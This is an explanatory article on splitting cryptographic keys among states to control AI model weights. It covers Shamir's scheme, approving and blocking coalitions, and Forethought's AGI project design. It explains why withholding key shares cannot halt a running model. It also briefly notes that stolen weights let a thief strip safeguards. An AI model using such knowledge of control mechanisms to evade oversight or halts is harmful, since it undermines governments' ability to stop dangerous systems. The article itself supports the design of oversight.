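# Why cryptographic keys cannot directly enforce a halt: approving and blocking coalitions in the shared control of AI models

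## What a shared key controls, and what a halt requires

In shared control of an AI model, several states or institutions each hold one piece of a cryptographic key, so that none of them can use the key alone. The key may unlock the model's files, or it may sign the permissions that the model's computers check before they run. The parties may also expect to use the key to halt the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Using the key cannot do this, because it only enables actions, such as decrypting a file or signing a message, and a halt is the absence of an action. The parties can instead withhold their pieces, but this works only if enough of them do so, and only against actions that still need the key.

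### Weights, encryption and signatures

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) can then run on only a few. A thief with the weights can strip out the safeguards and pass the model on, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives this danger as one reason to keep weights inside protective hardware. The agenda also gives a diplomatic reason, which is that keeping weights there could let states make commitments about a model's deployment that other states can verify.

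Encryption uses a key, which is a long secret number, to turn a file into apparent noise, and only someone with the right key can recover the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format for encrypted model files. Under its security standard, it should be computationally infeasible for an adversary without the key to recover the model or use it in any way, even if he can copy and inspect the whole file. *CryptoTensors* assumes that a trustworthy service looks after the keys, and it leaves the protection of that service out of scope. When rival governments are involved, providing a service they all trust is the hard part. Splitting the key removes the need for a single trusted custodian.

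A digital signature is evidence that someone approved a message, but it does not hide the message. The holder of a private signing key computes a tag for one particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder made the tag for that message.

Without the decryption key, the weights are unreadable, so encryption alone prevents their use. But one decryption produces plaintext (readable) weights, which anyone holding them can run and copy like any other file. Withholding the key no longer stops their use. A missing signature, by contrast, blocks a model only if an enforcing device (a chip, a secure module or a program) checks for signatures and won't run the model without them. Anyone who removes that check can run the model without a signature. Unlike a decryption, though, a signature can carry terms. For example, the parties can approve a particular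 model, in a particular data centre, until the end of the month.

Jackson, Martin and O'Keefe (1997), in *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of shared secret. One has a value fixed in advance, such as an enabling code. The other is an arbitrary number used only to prove, when the members reconstruct it, that an authorised group has agreed. Their example of the second kind is a bank that wants several employees to agree before a large transaction goes through. The bank enforces this requirement by refusing to pay without the number, which unlocks nothing itself.

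### Shamir's scheme

The standard way to split a key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. The numbers are so large because every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock, and eleven people form 462 groups of five.

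Shamir used a polynomial instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. A dealer can therefore hide the secret in such a polynomial and give each of *n* parties one point on it, called a share. Any *t* parties can combine their shares to recover the polynomial and the secret. The number *t* is the approval threshold (Shamir wrote *k*).

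Suppose three governments, A, B and C, want any two of them to be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. The dealer works modulo 11, which means that only the numbers 0 to 10 exist and every result gives way to its remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, and so has the line

q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the value at x = 0. The shares are the values at the next three points:

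- A receives q(1) = 10.
- B receives q(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
- C receives q(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

If A and B cooperate, they subtract their shares to find the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. B and C also find a slope of 3, and two steps back from B's point give 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

A on its own knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Every possible secret fits that fact, each with exactly one slope:

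| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope it would need | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer chose the slope at random, with equal chances for all eleven values, so A has no reason to prefer one column to another. A therefore learns nothing about the secret from its share, however fast its computers are. Half the digits of a password, by contrast, would shorten A's search. This result depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, A could infer from a share of 10 that the secret was below 10. Shamir proves the same result for any threshold *t*, showing that *t* − 1 shares leave every value of the secret equally likely. A real key needs a far larger prime than 11, but the steps are the same.

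Shamir's example was a company that signs cheques. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signature key, and a signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. The whole key briefly exists in one place, and a machine that secretly kept it could sign without the executives. Later work in threshold cryptography removes this weakness. Each party computes a partial result with its own share, and the partial results combine into a signature or a decryption without anyone assembling the key. Each new signature therefore needs the parties again, but once they have decrypted a model's weights, whoever holds the plaintext can use it without them.

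### Access structures

"Any two of three" is one example of an access structure, the list of all coalitions whose shares suffice to use the key. A coalition on the list is an approving coalition. *Linear Codes for Secret Sharing* (Fehr, 2025) gives the example of a firm with two directors and two managers, where a decision takes at least one of each. Of the sixteen possible coalitions (counting the empty one), nine approve. Four are pairs of one director and one manager, and the other five are larger coalitions that contain such a pair. The two directors cannot act alone, and neither can the two managers, so the rule cannot be stated as a minimum number of people.

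Giving important parties more shares cannot capture every such rule. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) shows this with only four parties. Suppose A and B can act together, as can C and D, but no other pair can. If A and B together reach the threshold, one of them must hold at least half the shares needed. The same is true of C and D. Those two parties can therefore reach the threshold together, although the rule forbids that pair. The remedy is to split the key twice. A receives a random number, and B receives the number that must be added to it to give the key. C and D receive a second, independent split of the same key. By nesting "and" and "or" in this way, Benaloh and Leichter can build a scheme for any rule that meets one condition.

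The condition is monotonicity, which means that adding members to an approving coalition never disables it. Benaloh and Leichter thought it hard to imagine a meaningful scheme without this property. If A and B can decrypt, then A, B and C can too, because they can ignore C's share.

This condition is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a halt, because it means that no share can count as a vote against. Suppose that A and B in the example above want to unlock a model and C thinks it dangerous. C has no share that cancels theirs, so A and B can decrypt the model even if C protests or walks out. C's refusal would block them only if the remaining parties were too few to decrypt. Shamir wrote in 1979 that a suitable choice of the two numbers lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. In his scheme, though, a minority can block only by withholding its shares.

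### Four meanings of "halt"

Keyholders who refuse to take part cannot stop an action that never needed the key, and people use the word "halt" for several different things. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates three capacities that authorities may want: restricting training, restricting inference (running a trained model) and restricting post-training (adjusting a trained model further). It treats emergency shutdown separately, with its own tools. For keys, it is more useful to ask what someone would have to do next and whether that step requires a decryption or a signature.

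A key directly controls whether a model can be unlocked. If every copy of the weights is encrypted and too few parties are willing to contribute their shares, nobody can run the model. The developer had the weights in plaintext during training, so this holds only if the developer kept no plaintext copy and nobody secretly assembled the key earlier.

A laboratory with chips, data and code can train a new model from scratch without any key shares, because there is nothing to decrypt. The key is needed only when the chips require a signed permission to start, or when the developer wants to build on existing weights that are still encrypted. The regime that Barnett describes for restraining AI development controls training through hardware, by gathering AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibiting runs above a set amount of computation. He strongly prefers intervening at this stage to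 intervening later, because once a dangerous model had been trained, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

A shared key gives the parties only partial control over deployment, the step at which a developer puts a model to work for users. If each new data centre receives the weights encrypted and needs the parties to unlock them, the parties can keep the model from running there by refusing. But a developer who already runs the model for its own staff can connect customers to the same machines without decrypting the weights again. Requiring the parties' joint signature for every release would help only if some device on those machines enforced the requirement.

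Withholding a shared key does not stop a model that is already running. Its weights are in the chips' memory in usable form, so it can keep producing text without the key, even if the parties destroy all their shares. Someone has to stop it by other means, such as ending the program or cutting the power. Barnett and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward, technically, as long as the model stays inside data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they doubt that shutdown is feasible at all, and the approaches they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. They do not see deleting the model as a solution either, because a state that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the weights should stay in a small number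 of physical locations, since oversight of inference has to cover every running copy.

Some designs could stop a running model, but they use a mechanism besides the key. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes splitting the weights among nine founding states and giving those states kill switches for the data centres. Chips could also require a licence that expires, so that a model could keep running only if the licence was renewed. In both cases a device has to stop the model, and the parties have to be able to rely on that device.

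A shared key therefore gives firm control over the first of these halts, conditional control over halts to training and deployment, and by itself no control over halting a model in operation. Even where control is firm, a party that wants a halt can only withhold its share and hope that enough others do the same. Since a key can only enable an action, the question is how a group can use keys to stop one.

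## Finding out who can block: the dual access structure

A coalition can block the use of a key by withholding its shares only if the remaining parties cannot use the key without those shares. The coalitions that can block in this way make up the dual access structure, which the parties can work out from the access structure before anyone deals the shares.

### Definition and threshold rules

The complement of a coalition consists of all the parties outside it. Csirmaz (2019), in *Secret sharing and duality*, defines the dual as the list of every coalition whose complement is not in the access structure. If P is the set of all parties and Γ is the access structure, the dual is

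Γ* = {X ⊆ P : P − X ∉ Γ}.

Its members are exactly the blocking coalitions, meaning those whose refusal leaves the remaining parties unable to use the key. The proof takes two lines:

1. If X refuses, only P − X remains, and because access structures are monotone, some of those parties can use the key only if all of them together can.
2. So X blocks if and only if P − X is not an approving coalition, which is the condition for X to belong to Γ*.

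Suppose that any *t* of *n* parties can use a key. If *k* parties refuse, the remaining *n* − *k* cannot use it when *n* − *k* is less than *t*, which means *k* is at least *n* − *t* + 1. The dual of a *t*-of-*n* rule is therefore an (*n* − *t* + 1)-of-*n* rule, and *n* − *t* + 1 is the halting threshold *h*. If nine states hold shares and any six can use the key, any four can block it. The number needed to block falls to one if the key needs all nine states, and rises to nine if any single state can use it.

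Taking the dual twice gives back the original rule. For a threshold rule, this follows from *n* − (*n* − *t* + 1) + 1 = *t*. It also holds for irregular rules, because X belongs to the dual of Γ* exactly when P − X cannot block, which is exactly when X can approve. The parties can therefore start by agreeing on which coalitions should be able to approve or which should be able to block, and either list determines the other.

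Adding a coalition to the access structure removes its complement from the dual, so for n parties the number of approving coalitions and the number of blocking coalitions always add up to 2ⁿ. If approval takes six of nine parties, 130 of the 512 possible coalitions can approve and 382 can block, including all 130 that can approve.

Shamir's padlock puzzle, with eleven scientists and a cabinet that any six can open, illustrates the dual. Each lock has six keyholders. If those six stay away, their lock stays shut, so they form a blocking coalition of the smallest possible size. A group can open the cabinet if it includes at least one keyholder for every lock, so an approving coalition is one that shares a member with every blocking coalition. Since the dual of the dual is the original, a blocking coalition is likewise one that shares a member with every approving coalition, which gives a method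 for finding the blocking coalitions of any rule.

### Rules that are not thresholds

The first step is to list the minimal approving coalitions, which are those that lose the ability to approve if any member leaves. The second is to find the minimal sets that contain at least one member of each, which are the minimal blocking coalitions. A blocking coalition needs a member from every listed coalition because any coalition it misses can still use the key, and one from each is enough because no listed coalition can then use the key without its cooperation. Minimal blocking coalitions can differ in size, since "minimal" means only that no member is superfluous.

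If four parties, A, B, C and D, have the minimal approving coalitions AB and ACD, then A can block alone because it belongs to both. A blocking coalition without A must include B, so that AB cannot approve, and either C or D, so that ACD cannot approve. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore A, BC and BD. C and D together cannot block, because A and B can approve without them.

With so few parties, the answer is easy to check by going through every way of dividing them into two sides. A side can block if the other side cannot use the key.

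| One side | Other side | Side that can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | ABCD | ABCD |
| A | BCD | neither |
| B | ACD | ACD |
| C | ABD | ABD |
| D | ABC | ABC |
| AB | CD | AB |
| AC | BD | neither |
| AD | BC | neither |

If a rule is written as a formula, a quicker way to find its dual is to change each "and" to "or" and each "or" to "and". Jackson and colleagues treat an access structure as a logical expression, with a plus sign for "or" and adjacent letters for "and". The example becomes AB + ACD, or A(B + CD). Its dual is A + B(C + D), which expands to A + BC + BD. The exchange works because a coalition can defeat an "and" by defeating any one part, but has to defeat every part of an "or".

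The two lists can look very different, as in the firm described earlier, where a decision needs at least one of two directors and at least one of two managers. Exchanging "and" and "or" in that rule gives the rule for blocking, which takes both directors or both managers. One director and one manager can approve a decision together, but they cannot block one, because the other director and the other manager can approve it without them.

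### Rival approvals and deadlocks

Game theorists studied these lists before cryptographers did. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described games in which every coalition either wins or has no power. If "winning" means "able to use the key", a simple game is an access structure. Valentiner and Volić (2025), in *The topology of simple games*, define the dual of a game the same way cryptographers define the dual of an access structure. They first use "blocking" only for a losing coalition whose complement also loses, which excludes coalitions that can both approve and block. Later they equate the blocking coalitions with the winning coalitions of the dual game, which is true only if "blocking" includes the coalitions they first excluded.

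The literature on simple games has many examples in which a player's power doesn't match their number of votes. In one example from Valentiner and Volić, three players have 4, 3 and 2 votes and need 5 to win. Any two of them reach 5, so the player with 4 votes has no more power to approve or block than the player with 2. A player can also hold a share and have no power. If A and B each hold three shares of a key, C holds one, and the threshold is six, then A and B can use the key without C, and neither can use it without the other. C's share is valid but never makes a difference, and game theorists call such a player a dummy. A dummy belongs to no minimal approving or blocking coalition, so a state in C's position would have no say in a halt. Listing the coalitions shows which players are dummies, which may not be clear from the share counts.

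A party that can block alone is called a vetoer. Valentiner and Volić give the example of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, where a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. A key could imitate this rule by requiring the shares of all five permanent members and any four of the ten elected members. Its minimal blocking coalitions would be each permanent member alone and any seven elected members. The key would treat abstention differently, however. A permanent member can abstain in the Council and let a resolution pass, but one who abstained with the key would withhold a required share and therefore block.

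If 2*t* is at most *n*, two coalitions with no member in common can both use the key. When the key needs four of nine members, for example, one group of four could sign a permission for one model while another group of four signed one for a rival model. Neither group could stop the other, because blocking takes six members. If 2*t* is greater than *n*, the members outside an approving coalition are always too few to approve, so every approving coalition can also block. Game theorists call a rule with this property proper. Under such a rule, the states that agree to one use of the key can prevent the next one if they change their minds.

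The opposite problem is a deadlock, in which the parties divide into two sides and neither can use the key. A rule without deadlocks is called strong. A threshold rule deadlocks only when both sides have fewer than *t* members, which is possible only if *n* is at most 2*t* − 2. A five-of-nine rule has no deadlocks, since one side always has at least five members. It is also proper, and it is its own dual because 9 − 5 + 1 = 5, so any five can approve and any five can block. A six-of-nine rule deadlocks when the parties split five against four, and a seven-of-nine rule also deadlocks when they split six against three.

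As *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) explains, a rule is self-dual exactly when it is both proper and strong, which means that however the parties split into two sides, exactly one side can use the key. Other authors call such rules constant-sum, zero-sum or, confusingly, strong. A threshold rule is self-dual only if 2*t* = *n* + 1, so the number of parties must be odd. Ten states could still have a self-dual rule by giving one of them two of eleven shares and setting the threshold at six.

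A deadlock is easy to overlook when the rule is irregular. Valentiner and Volić present as self-dual a game that can deadlock. Two large players have 4 votes each, four small players have 1 each, and 7 votes win. They correctly observe that no winning coalition leaves enough votes for another, so the game is proper. But it is not strong, because if each large player joins with two small ones, both sides have 6 votes and neither wins. Giving one small player a second vote would remove the tie, because 13 votes cannot divide evenly.

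To find deadlocks reliably, the parties have to look for a way to split themselves into two groups so that every minimal approving coalition has members in both. *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) links this task to set splitting, a problem with no known method that stays fast as the number of parties grows. This hardly matters for a handful of states, because a computer can quickly check all 256 possible splits of nine parties, or all 524,288 splits of twenty.

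Voting theorists usually regard deadlocks as a defect. *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* (2013) cites Ramamurthy's warning about paralysis when a losing coalition can obstruct a decision. For parties who want a halt, however, obstruction may be the purpose of the rule. If a coalition can block but not approve, the result is a deadlock, because neither it nor its complement can use the key. Under a rule without deadlocks, therefore, only coalitions that can approve can block. For example, if any five of nine states can use the key, four worried states cannot stop the other five from using it.

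In a deadlock the key goes unused, so the outcome is whatever happens without it. If the only copy of the model is encrypted, it stays encrypted, as the objectors wanted. But the parties may also need the key for protective measures, such as signing a security update or moving the weights to a safer site, and a deadlock prevents those too. The parties should therefore consider what each use of the key is for when they choose which coalitions may block it.

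### Sharing a secret under the dual rule

The parties might also want to deal shares of another secret under the dual rule, so that blocking coalitions could recover it. For a large and useful class of schemes, this doesn't make the shares larger.

A secret-sharing scheme is linear if the dealer computes every share by adding fixed multiples of the secret and of some random numbers. Shamir's scheme is one example. Another realises the rule in which AB and ACD are the minimal approving coalitions. The dealer works modulo 11, starts with a secret *s*, and picks two random numbers, *r* and *u*. The shares are:

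- A receives *r*.
- B receives *s* − *r*.
- C receives *u*.
- D receives *s* − *r* − *u*.

A and B add their shares to obtain *s*. A, C and D can also obtain *s* by adding theirs, because C's and D's shares add up to B's. If *s* = 7, *r* = 3 and *u* = 9, the secret and the four shares form the row (7, 3, 4, 9, 6).

All the rows that the dealer could produce make up a linear code. The dual code contains every row that gives zero, modulo 11, when someone multiplies it entry by entry with any row of the original code and adds up the results. For this scheme, the rows of the dual code have the form

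(−*a*, *a*, *a* − *v*, *v*, *v*),

where *a* and *v* can be any numbers. One of them is (5, 6, 4, 2, 2). Multiplying it with (7, 3, 4, 9, 6) gives 35 + 18 + 16 + 18 + 12 = 99, which is nine times eleven and so equals zero modulo 11.

Suppose the dealer now shares a secret using a row of the dual code. The first entry is the secret, and the others are the shares for A, B, C and D. A holds *a* and can change its sign to get the secret, −*a*. B and C can add their shares to get *a*, and so can B and D. C and D hold the same number, *v*, which reveals nothing about *a*. The minimal approving coalitions of this new scheme are therefore A, BC and BD, which are the minimal blocking coalitions of the old one.

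This works in general because every row of the dual code is an equation that the original secret and shares satisfy, and every row of the original code is an equation that the dual secret and shares satisfy. If a coalition can approve in the original scheme, some equation gives the secret in terms of the coalition's shares alone. The corresponding row of the dual code has a nonzero secret and zeros for everyone outside the coalition. The outsiders could also receive all zeros when the secret is zero, so they cannot recover it in the dual scheme. If a coalition cannot approve in the original scheme, some row of the original code has a nonzero secret and zeros for all the coalition's members. As an equation for the dual scheme, that row lets the outsiders recover the secret from their shares. A coalition can therefore recover the dual secret exactly when its complement cannot approve. Fehr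 uses a related correspondence, between access structures and the minimal rows of the dual code, to construct schemes for given rules.

In both schemes, each party receives one number as large as the secret. Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, notes that, in general, if a linear scheme realises a rule, another realises the dual with the same total share size. Csirmaz shows that, among linear schemes, the smallest possible size of the largest share, relative to the secret, is also the same for a rule and its dual.

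### Csirmaz's theorem on 174 participants

Nonlinear schemes can use smaller shares than linear ones, but nobody knows whether they can always realise an access structure and its dual with equally small shares. Csirmaz measures share size by the ratio of the largest share's size to the secret's size. This ratio is at least 1 if every party matters, and an access structure is ideal if some scheme realises it with a ratio of exactly 1. Whether the dual of an ideal structure is always ideal is an old open question.

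Csirmaz answers this question for a slightly weaker kind of scheme, which allows negligible errors. An approving coalition may have a tiny probability of failing to recover the secret, and other coalitions may learn a tiny amount about it. He constructs an access structure on 174 participants that is ideal in this relaxed sense but whose dual is not.

Csirmaz starts from an example by Tarik Kaced with five random bits that depend on one another. Any five random variables must obey certain inequalities that limit how much information they can have in common, and one of these requires a particular sum to be at least zero. For Kaced's bits the sum is about 0.108. The dual of the example prescribes amounts of information for which the sum is about −0.072, so no random variables, including shares, can have them. Csirmaz then adjusts and enlarges the example until all the amounts are whole numbers,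 and cuts the five variables into 175 pieces of equal size. One piece serves as the secret, and the other 174 are the participants' shares.

The theorem leaves the question open for exact schemes, in which approving coalitions always recover the secret and the others learn nothing. Csirmaz suspects that a rule and its dual sometimes need shares of different sizes, relative to the secret, but he could not find an example even among ideal structures. One obstacle is that every ideal structure he knew of came from a linear scheme, and linear schemes cannot provide such an example. *On Ideal and Weakly-Ideal Access Structures* (Kaboli, Khazaei and Parviz, 2020) reports that researchers had tried for more than two decades to find out whether all ideal structures come from linear schemes, in a slightly broader sense of "linear".

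Recent work has settled the question for schemes with very small shares. *Four-Entropic Matroids Are Quaternary* (2026) proves that any structure with an ideal scheme in which the secret and the shares each take four possible values also has an ideal linear scheme. *Five-Entropic Matroids Are Quinary* (2026) proves the same for five values. The duals of all these structures are therefore ideal too. However, no general test is possible, because ideal schemes correspond to combinatorial objects called matroids, and *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (2022) proves that no algorithm can decide for every matroid whether random variables can realise it.

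A 2021 theorem used to be another reason to suspect that some duals need much larger shares than the original rules. In *Upslices, Downslices, and Secret-Sharing with Complexity of 1.5n*, Applebaum and Nir proved that at least one of three large gaps must exist: some rules need far smaller shares than their duals, general schemes need far smaller shares than linear ones in the worst case, or the hardest rules need far larger shares than typical rules from a certain random family. Nir has since proved that the second gap exists, so the theorem is no longer evidence of a gap between rules and their duals.

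States sharing a key can set the question aside, because linear schemes exist for every access structure and need only small shares when there are few parties. Nir's construction realises any rule among *n* parties with shares at most 2^(⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1) + 1 times as large as the secret, where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n*, rounded up. For nine parties the limit is 17 times, so a 256-bit key would need shares of at most 544 bytes for either the rule or its dual.

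### Why a key for the blocking coalitions does not make a halt

Sharing a secret under the dual rule takes little work, so the parties might create a second key for the blocking coalitions and call it the halt key. In the example with A, B, C and D, A could use this key alone, and B could use it with either C or D. Any of these coalitions could sign a "stop" message.

But signing is again a positive action. The signature is a stop order, which has no effect in a data centre unless a device there receives it and shuts the model down. Withholding a share does not require a device to act on a message. The signature is also unnecessary for anything that still needs the first key, because A and D cannot unlock the model if B and C refuse to contribute their shares.

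The second key also has blocking coalitions. These are the same coalitions that can approve with the first key, because the dual of the dual is the original rule. If A and B want to run the model, they can unlock it with the first key and withhold their shares of the second, and C and D will be unable to sign a stop order.

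## Setting the approval threshold from the halting threshold

A second key does not give objectors the power to halt, so the parties have to build that power into the threshold of the key they already share. They can first agree how many objectors should be enough to stop the key's use, and then work out how many parties must approve.

### Converting one threshold into the other

Rearranging the earlier formula for the halting threshold gives the approval threshold:

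t = n − h + 1.

For nine parties it gives these pairs:

| Parties needed to halt (h) | Parties needed to approve (t) | Missing shares the key can survive | Stolen shares the key can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The table stops at *h* = 5 because any lower approval threshold would permit rival approvals.

The key can always survive exactly *h* − 1 missing shares, so the parties cannot have a key that two refusals block but two breakdowns do not. The number of missing shares the key can survive and the number of stolen shares it can survive add up to *n* − 1, which is eight here. For protecting an encryption key, Shamir favoured the balanced case, *n* = 2*t* − 1, because the key then survives the loss of almost half the shares and the theft of almost half. With nine parties, this is the five-of-nine rule.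 A group that wants to make halting easier has to raise the approval threshold above five, and each increase of one lets the key survive one more stolen share but one fewer missing share.

The parties also need to repeat the conversion whenever their number changes. In Shamir's scheme, a dealer can issue shares to new members without changing anyone else's, provided *t* stays the same, but this raises the halting threshold. If three states join a six-of-nine arrangement this way, any six of twelve can approve, and it takes seven to halt instead of four. Keeping *h* at four would mean raising *t* to nine and dealing new shares to everyone. The original members would also have to destroy their old shares, because any six of them could still use those to recover the key. A departure lowers the halting threshold. If one of the nine leaves and destroys its share, any three of the remaining eight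 can halt. The halting threshold changes less if the agreement fixes *t* as a fraction of the membership. Two-thirds of twelve is eight, which gives a halting threshold of five.

### Forethought's nine founding members

Forethought's January 2026 proposal for an international AGI project includes a key rule and a set of voting rules, and different coalitions can block under each. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

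If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders so that two-thirds of the founders are needed to decrypt them. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's scheme as one possible method. Decryption would take six of the nine founders, so the halting threshold is four. Any four founders, whatever their size, could keep the weights locked. The US would need three others to do so.

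Votes follow equity instead. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The proposal reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models themselves, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions require a simple majority, which the US has on its own. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

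A coalition can block a major decision by defeating just one of these conditions. Four of the smaller founders can block a decision by withholding their agreement, although they would have only about 7.5% of the votes if the eight divided their 15% equally. The US can block one alone, because everyone else together has 48% of the votes.

The US veto does not prevent the other founders from using the key. Suppose six of the other eight founders want to deploy a model and the US votes against. The decision fails, but the six can still combine their shares and unlock the weights, because the cryptography does not depend on the result of a vote. They would be breaking the project's rules, but they would have somewhere to run the model, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the US.

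Forethought may not mind this gap, since the encryption is meant to guard against defection by the US, such as taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. This requires the founders to hold equal key shares. *Characterizing Ideal Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing*, by Beimel, Tassa and Weinreb, uses a company's shareholders as its example of parties with different weights. If the founders' weights matched their equity, the US would have 52 of 67, about 78%, and could unlock the model alone under a two-thirds threshold.

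The founders could still use weights to give the US a veto over the key without letting it act alone. When all the weights are whole numbers, the conversion works as before, with the total weight in place of *n*. Suppose the US receives four shares, the others receive one each, and the threshold is nine of the twelve. The weight needed to block is then 12 − 9 + 1 = 4, so the US alone or any four of the others can block. The US would need five partners to unlock the model. This would bring the key closer to the rule for major decisions, but if the US lost its shares, nobody could use the key again.

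The voting rules also have a weakness. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote, so the US could hold a larger share of the votes than its 52% share of the equity. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, only 78% of the equity could carry votes, and the US would have exactly two-thirds of them. Only the founders' condition would then stop the US from taking major decisions alone. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits both this condition and the divided key, and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that text, the US could then deploy a model, release its weights or even amend the treaty without any other state. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the omission may be an oversight. Anyone who turned the draft into a real treaty would have to restore the condition.

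It is also unclear which voting rule would apply to a halt. Ending a deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders if it counts as a major decision, but the US could settle it alone if it counts as an ordinary one. Either way, four of the smaller founders could have kept the weights locked at the start but could not pass a vote to halt the deployment later. To halt it, they would have to rely on the kill switches that Forethought proposes separately.

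### How often an easily blocked key fails

A low halting threshold makes the key less reliable, because the absence of a few parties has the same effect as their refusal. This matters most when the parties have to sign often. Suppose a model runs under a licence that the parties have to renew every week. If each party signs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least *t* of them sign is

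P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* parties from *n*.

Let *p* be 0.95, so each party misses one signing in twenty on average. All nine sign with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.630. Exactly eight sign with probability 9 × 0.95⁸ × 0.05, or about 0.299. An eight-of-nine rule therefore succeeds with probability 0.929. The other rows of this table add further terms, and the figures for a year assume that the weeks are independent too.

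| h | t | One renewal succeeds | All 52 weekly renewals succeed | Expected failures in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.630 | 1 in 27 billion | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.929 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.992 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9994 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99997 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how reliably nine governments would sign. But they show how steeply failures increase toward the top of the table. Lowering the number of objectors needed to halt from four to two raises the expected number of failures from about one in thirty years to nearly four a year.

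An eight-of-nine rule would be as dependable as a six-of-nine rule with *p* = 0.95 if each party missed only about one signing in 230. A nine-of-nine rule would require each to miss no more than about one in 14,000. The parties could also retry failed signings. With three independent attempts each week, they would complete every weekly signing for a year under the eight-of-nine rule with probability 0.98. But a state whose equipment is broken on Monday may well have the same problem on Tuesday, so the real gain would be smaller.

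Absences are unlikely to be independent between states either. Several parties may use the same software, depend on the same network or close their offices for the same holiday. Suppose that in one week out of a hundred, a shared failure removes at least five of the nine parties. The six-of-nine rule's chance of getting through the year then drops from 0.97 to 0.57. Lowering the approval threshold to five raises it only to 0.59. The parties would then gain more from using different equipment from one another than from changing the threshold.

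The independent case exaggerates the difference between thresholds if the parties tend to be absent at the same time. If all nine were always present or absent together, every rule in the table would succeed with probability 0.95. That is lower than the 0.9994 for the six-of-nine rule when absences are independent, but higher than the 0.630 for the nine-of-nine rule.

Absences also help objectors. Under a six-of-nine rule, three states that refuse every week are one short of a blocking coalition. But a renewal then needs signatures from all six of the others, which it gets with probability 0.735, so the three objectors would stop about a quarter of the renewals without persuading anybody. When the parties repeat an action, *h* is the number of objectors that can be certain of a halt, but a smaller group may get one by waiting until another party is absent.

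All these drawbacks are much smaller for a key that the parties use once, to unlock a model's weights at a new site. If two states are absent, the others can wait a week.

### Telling a refusal from a lost share

A missing party may never come back. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of the specialists who design schemes like these, had this problem in 2025. It planned an election using an electronic voting system called Helios, and each of the three members of its election committee held part of the key needed to decrypt the result (IACR, 2025). All three had to take part, so the approval threshold was three of three and the halting threshold was one.

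On 21 November, IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, which it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had supplied their parts of the decryption, but nobody could obtain or verify the result without the third. The association voided the election and started another with the same candidates and list of voters, to run until 20 December. It also replaced the trustee, who had resigned, promised a written procedure for handling keys, and changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

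The original rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or determine the outcome. Heise's *WTF*, a German news report, suggests that the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Under the new rule two trustees can collude, a risk the association accepted so that it could survive the loss of one key.

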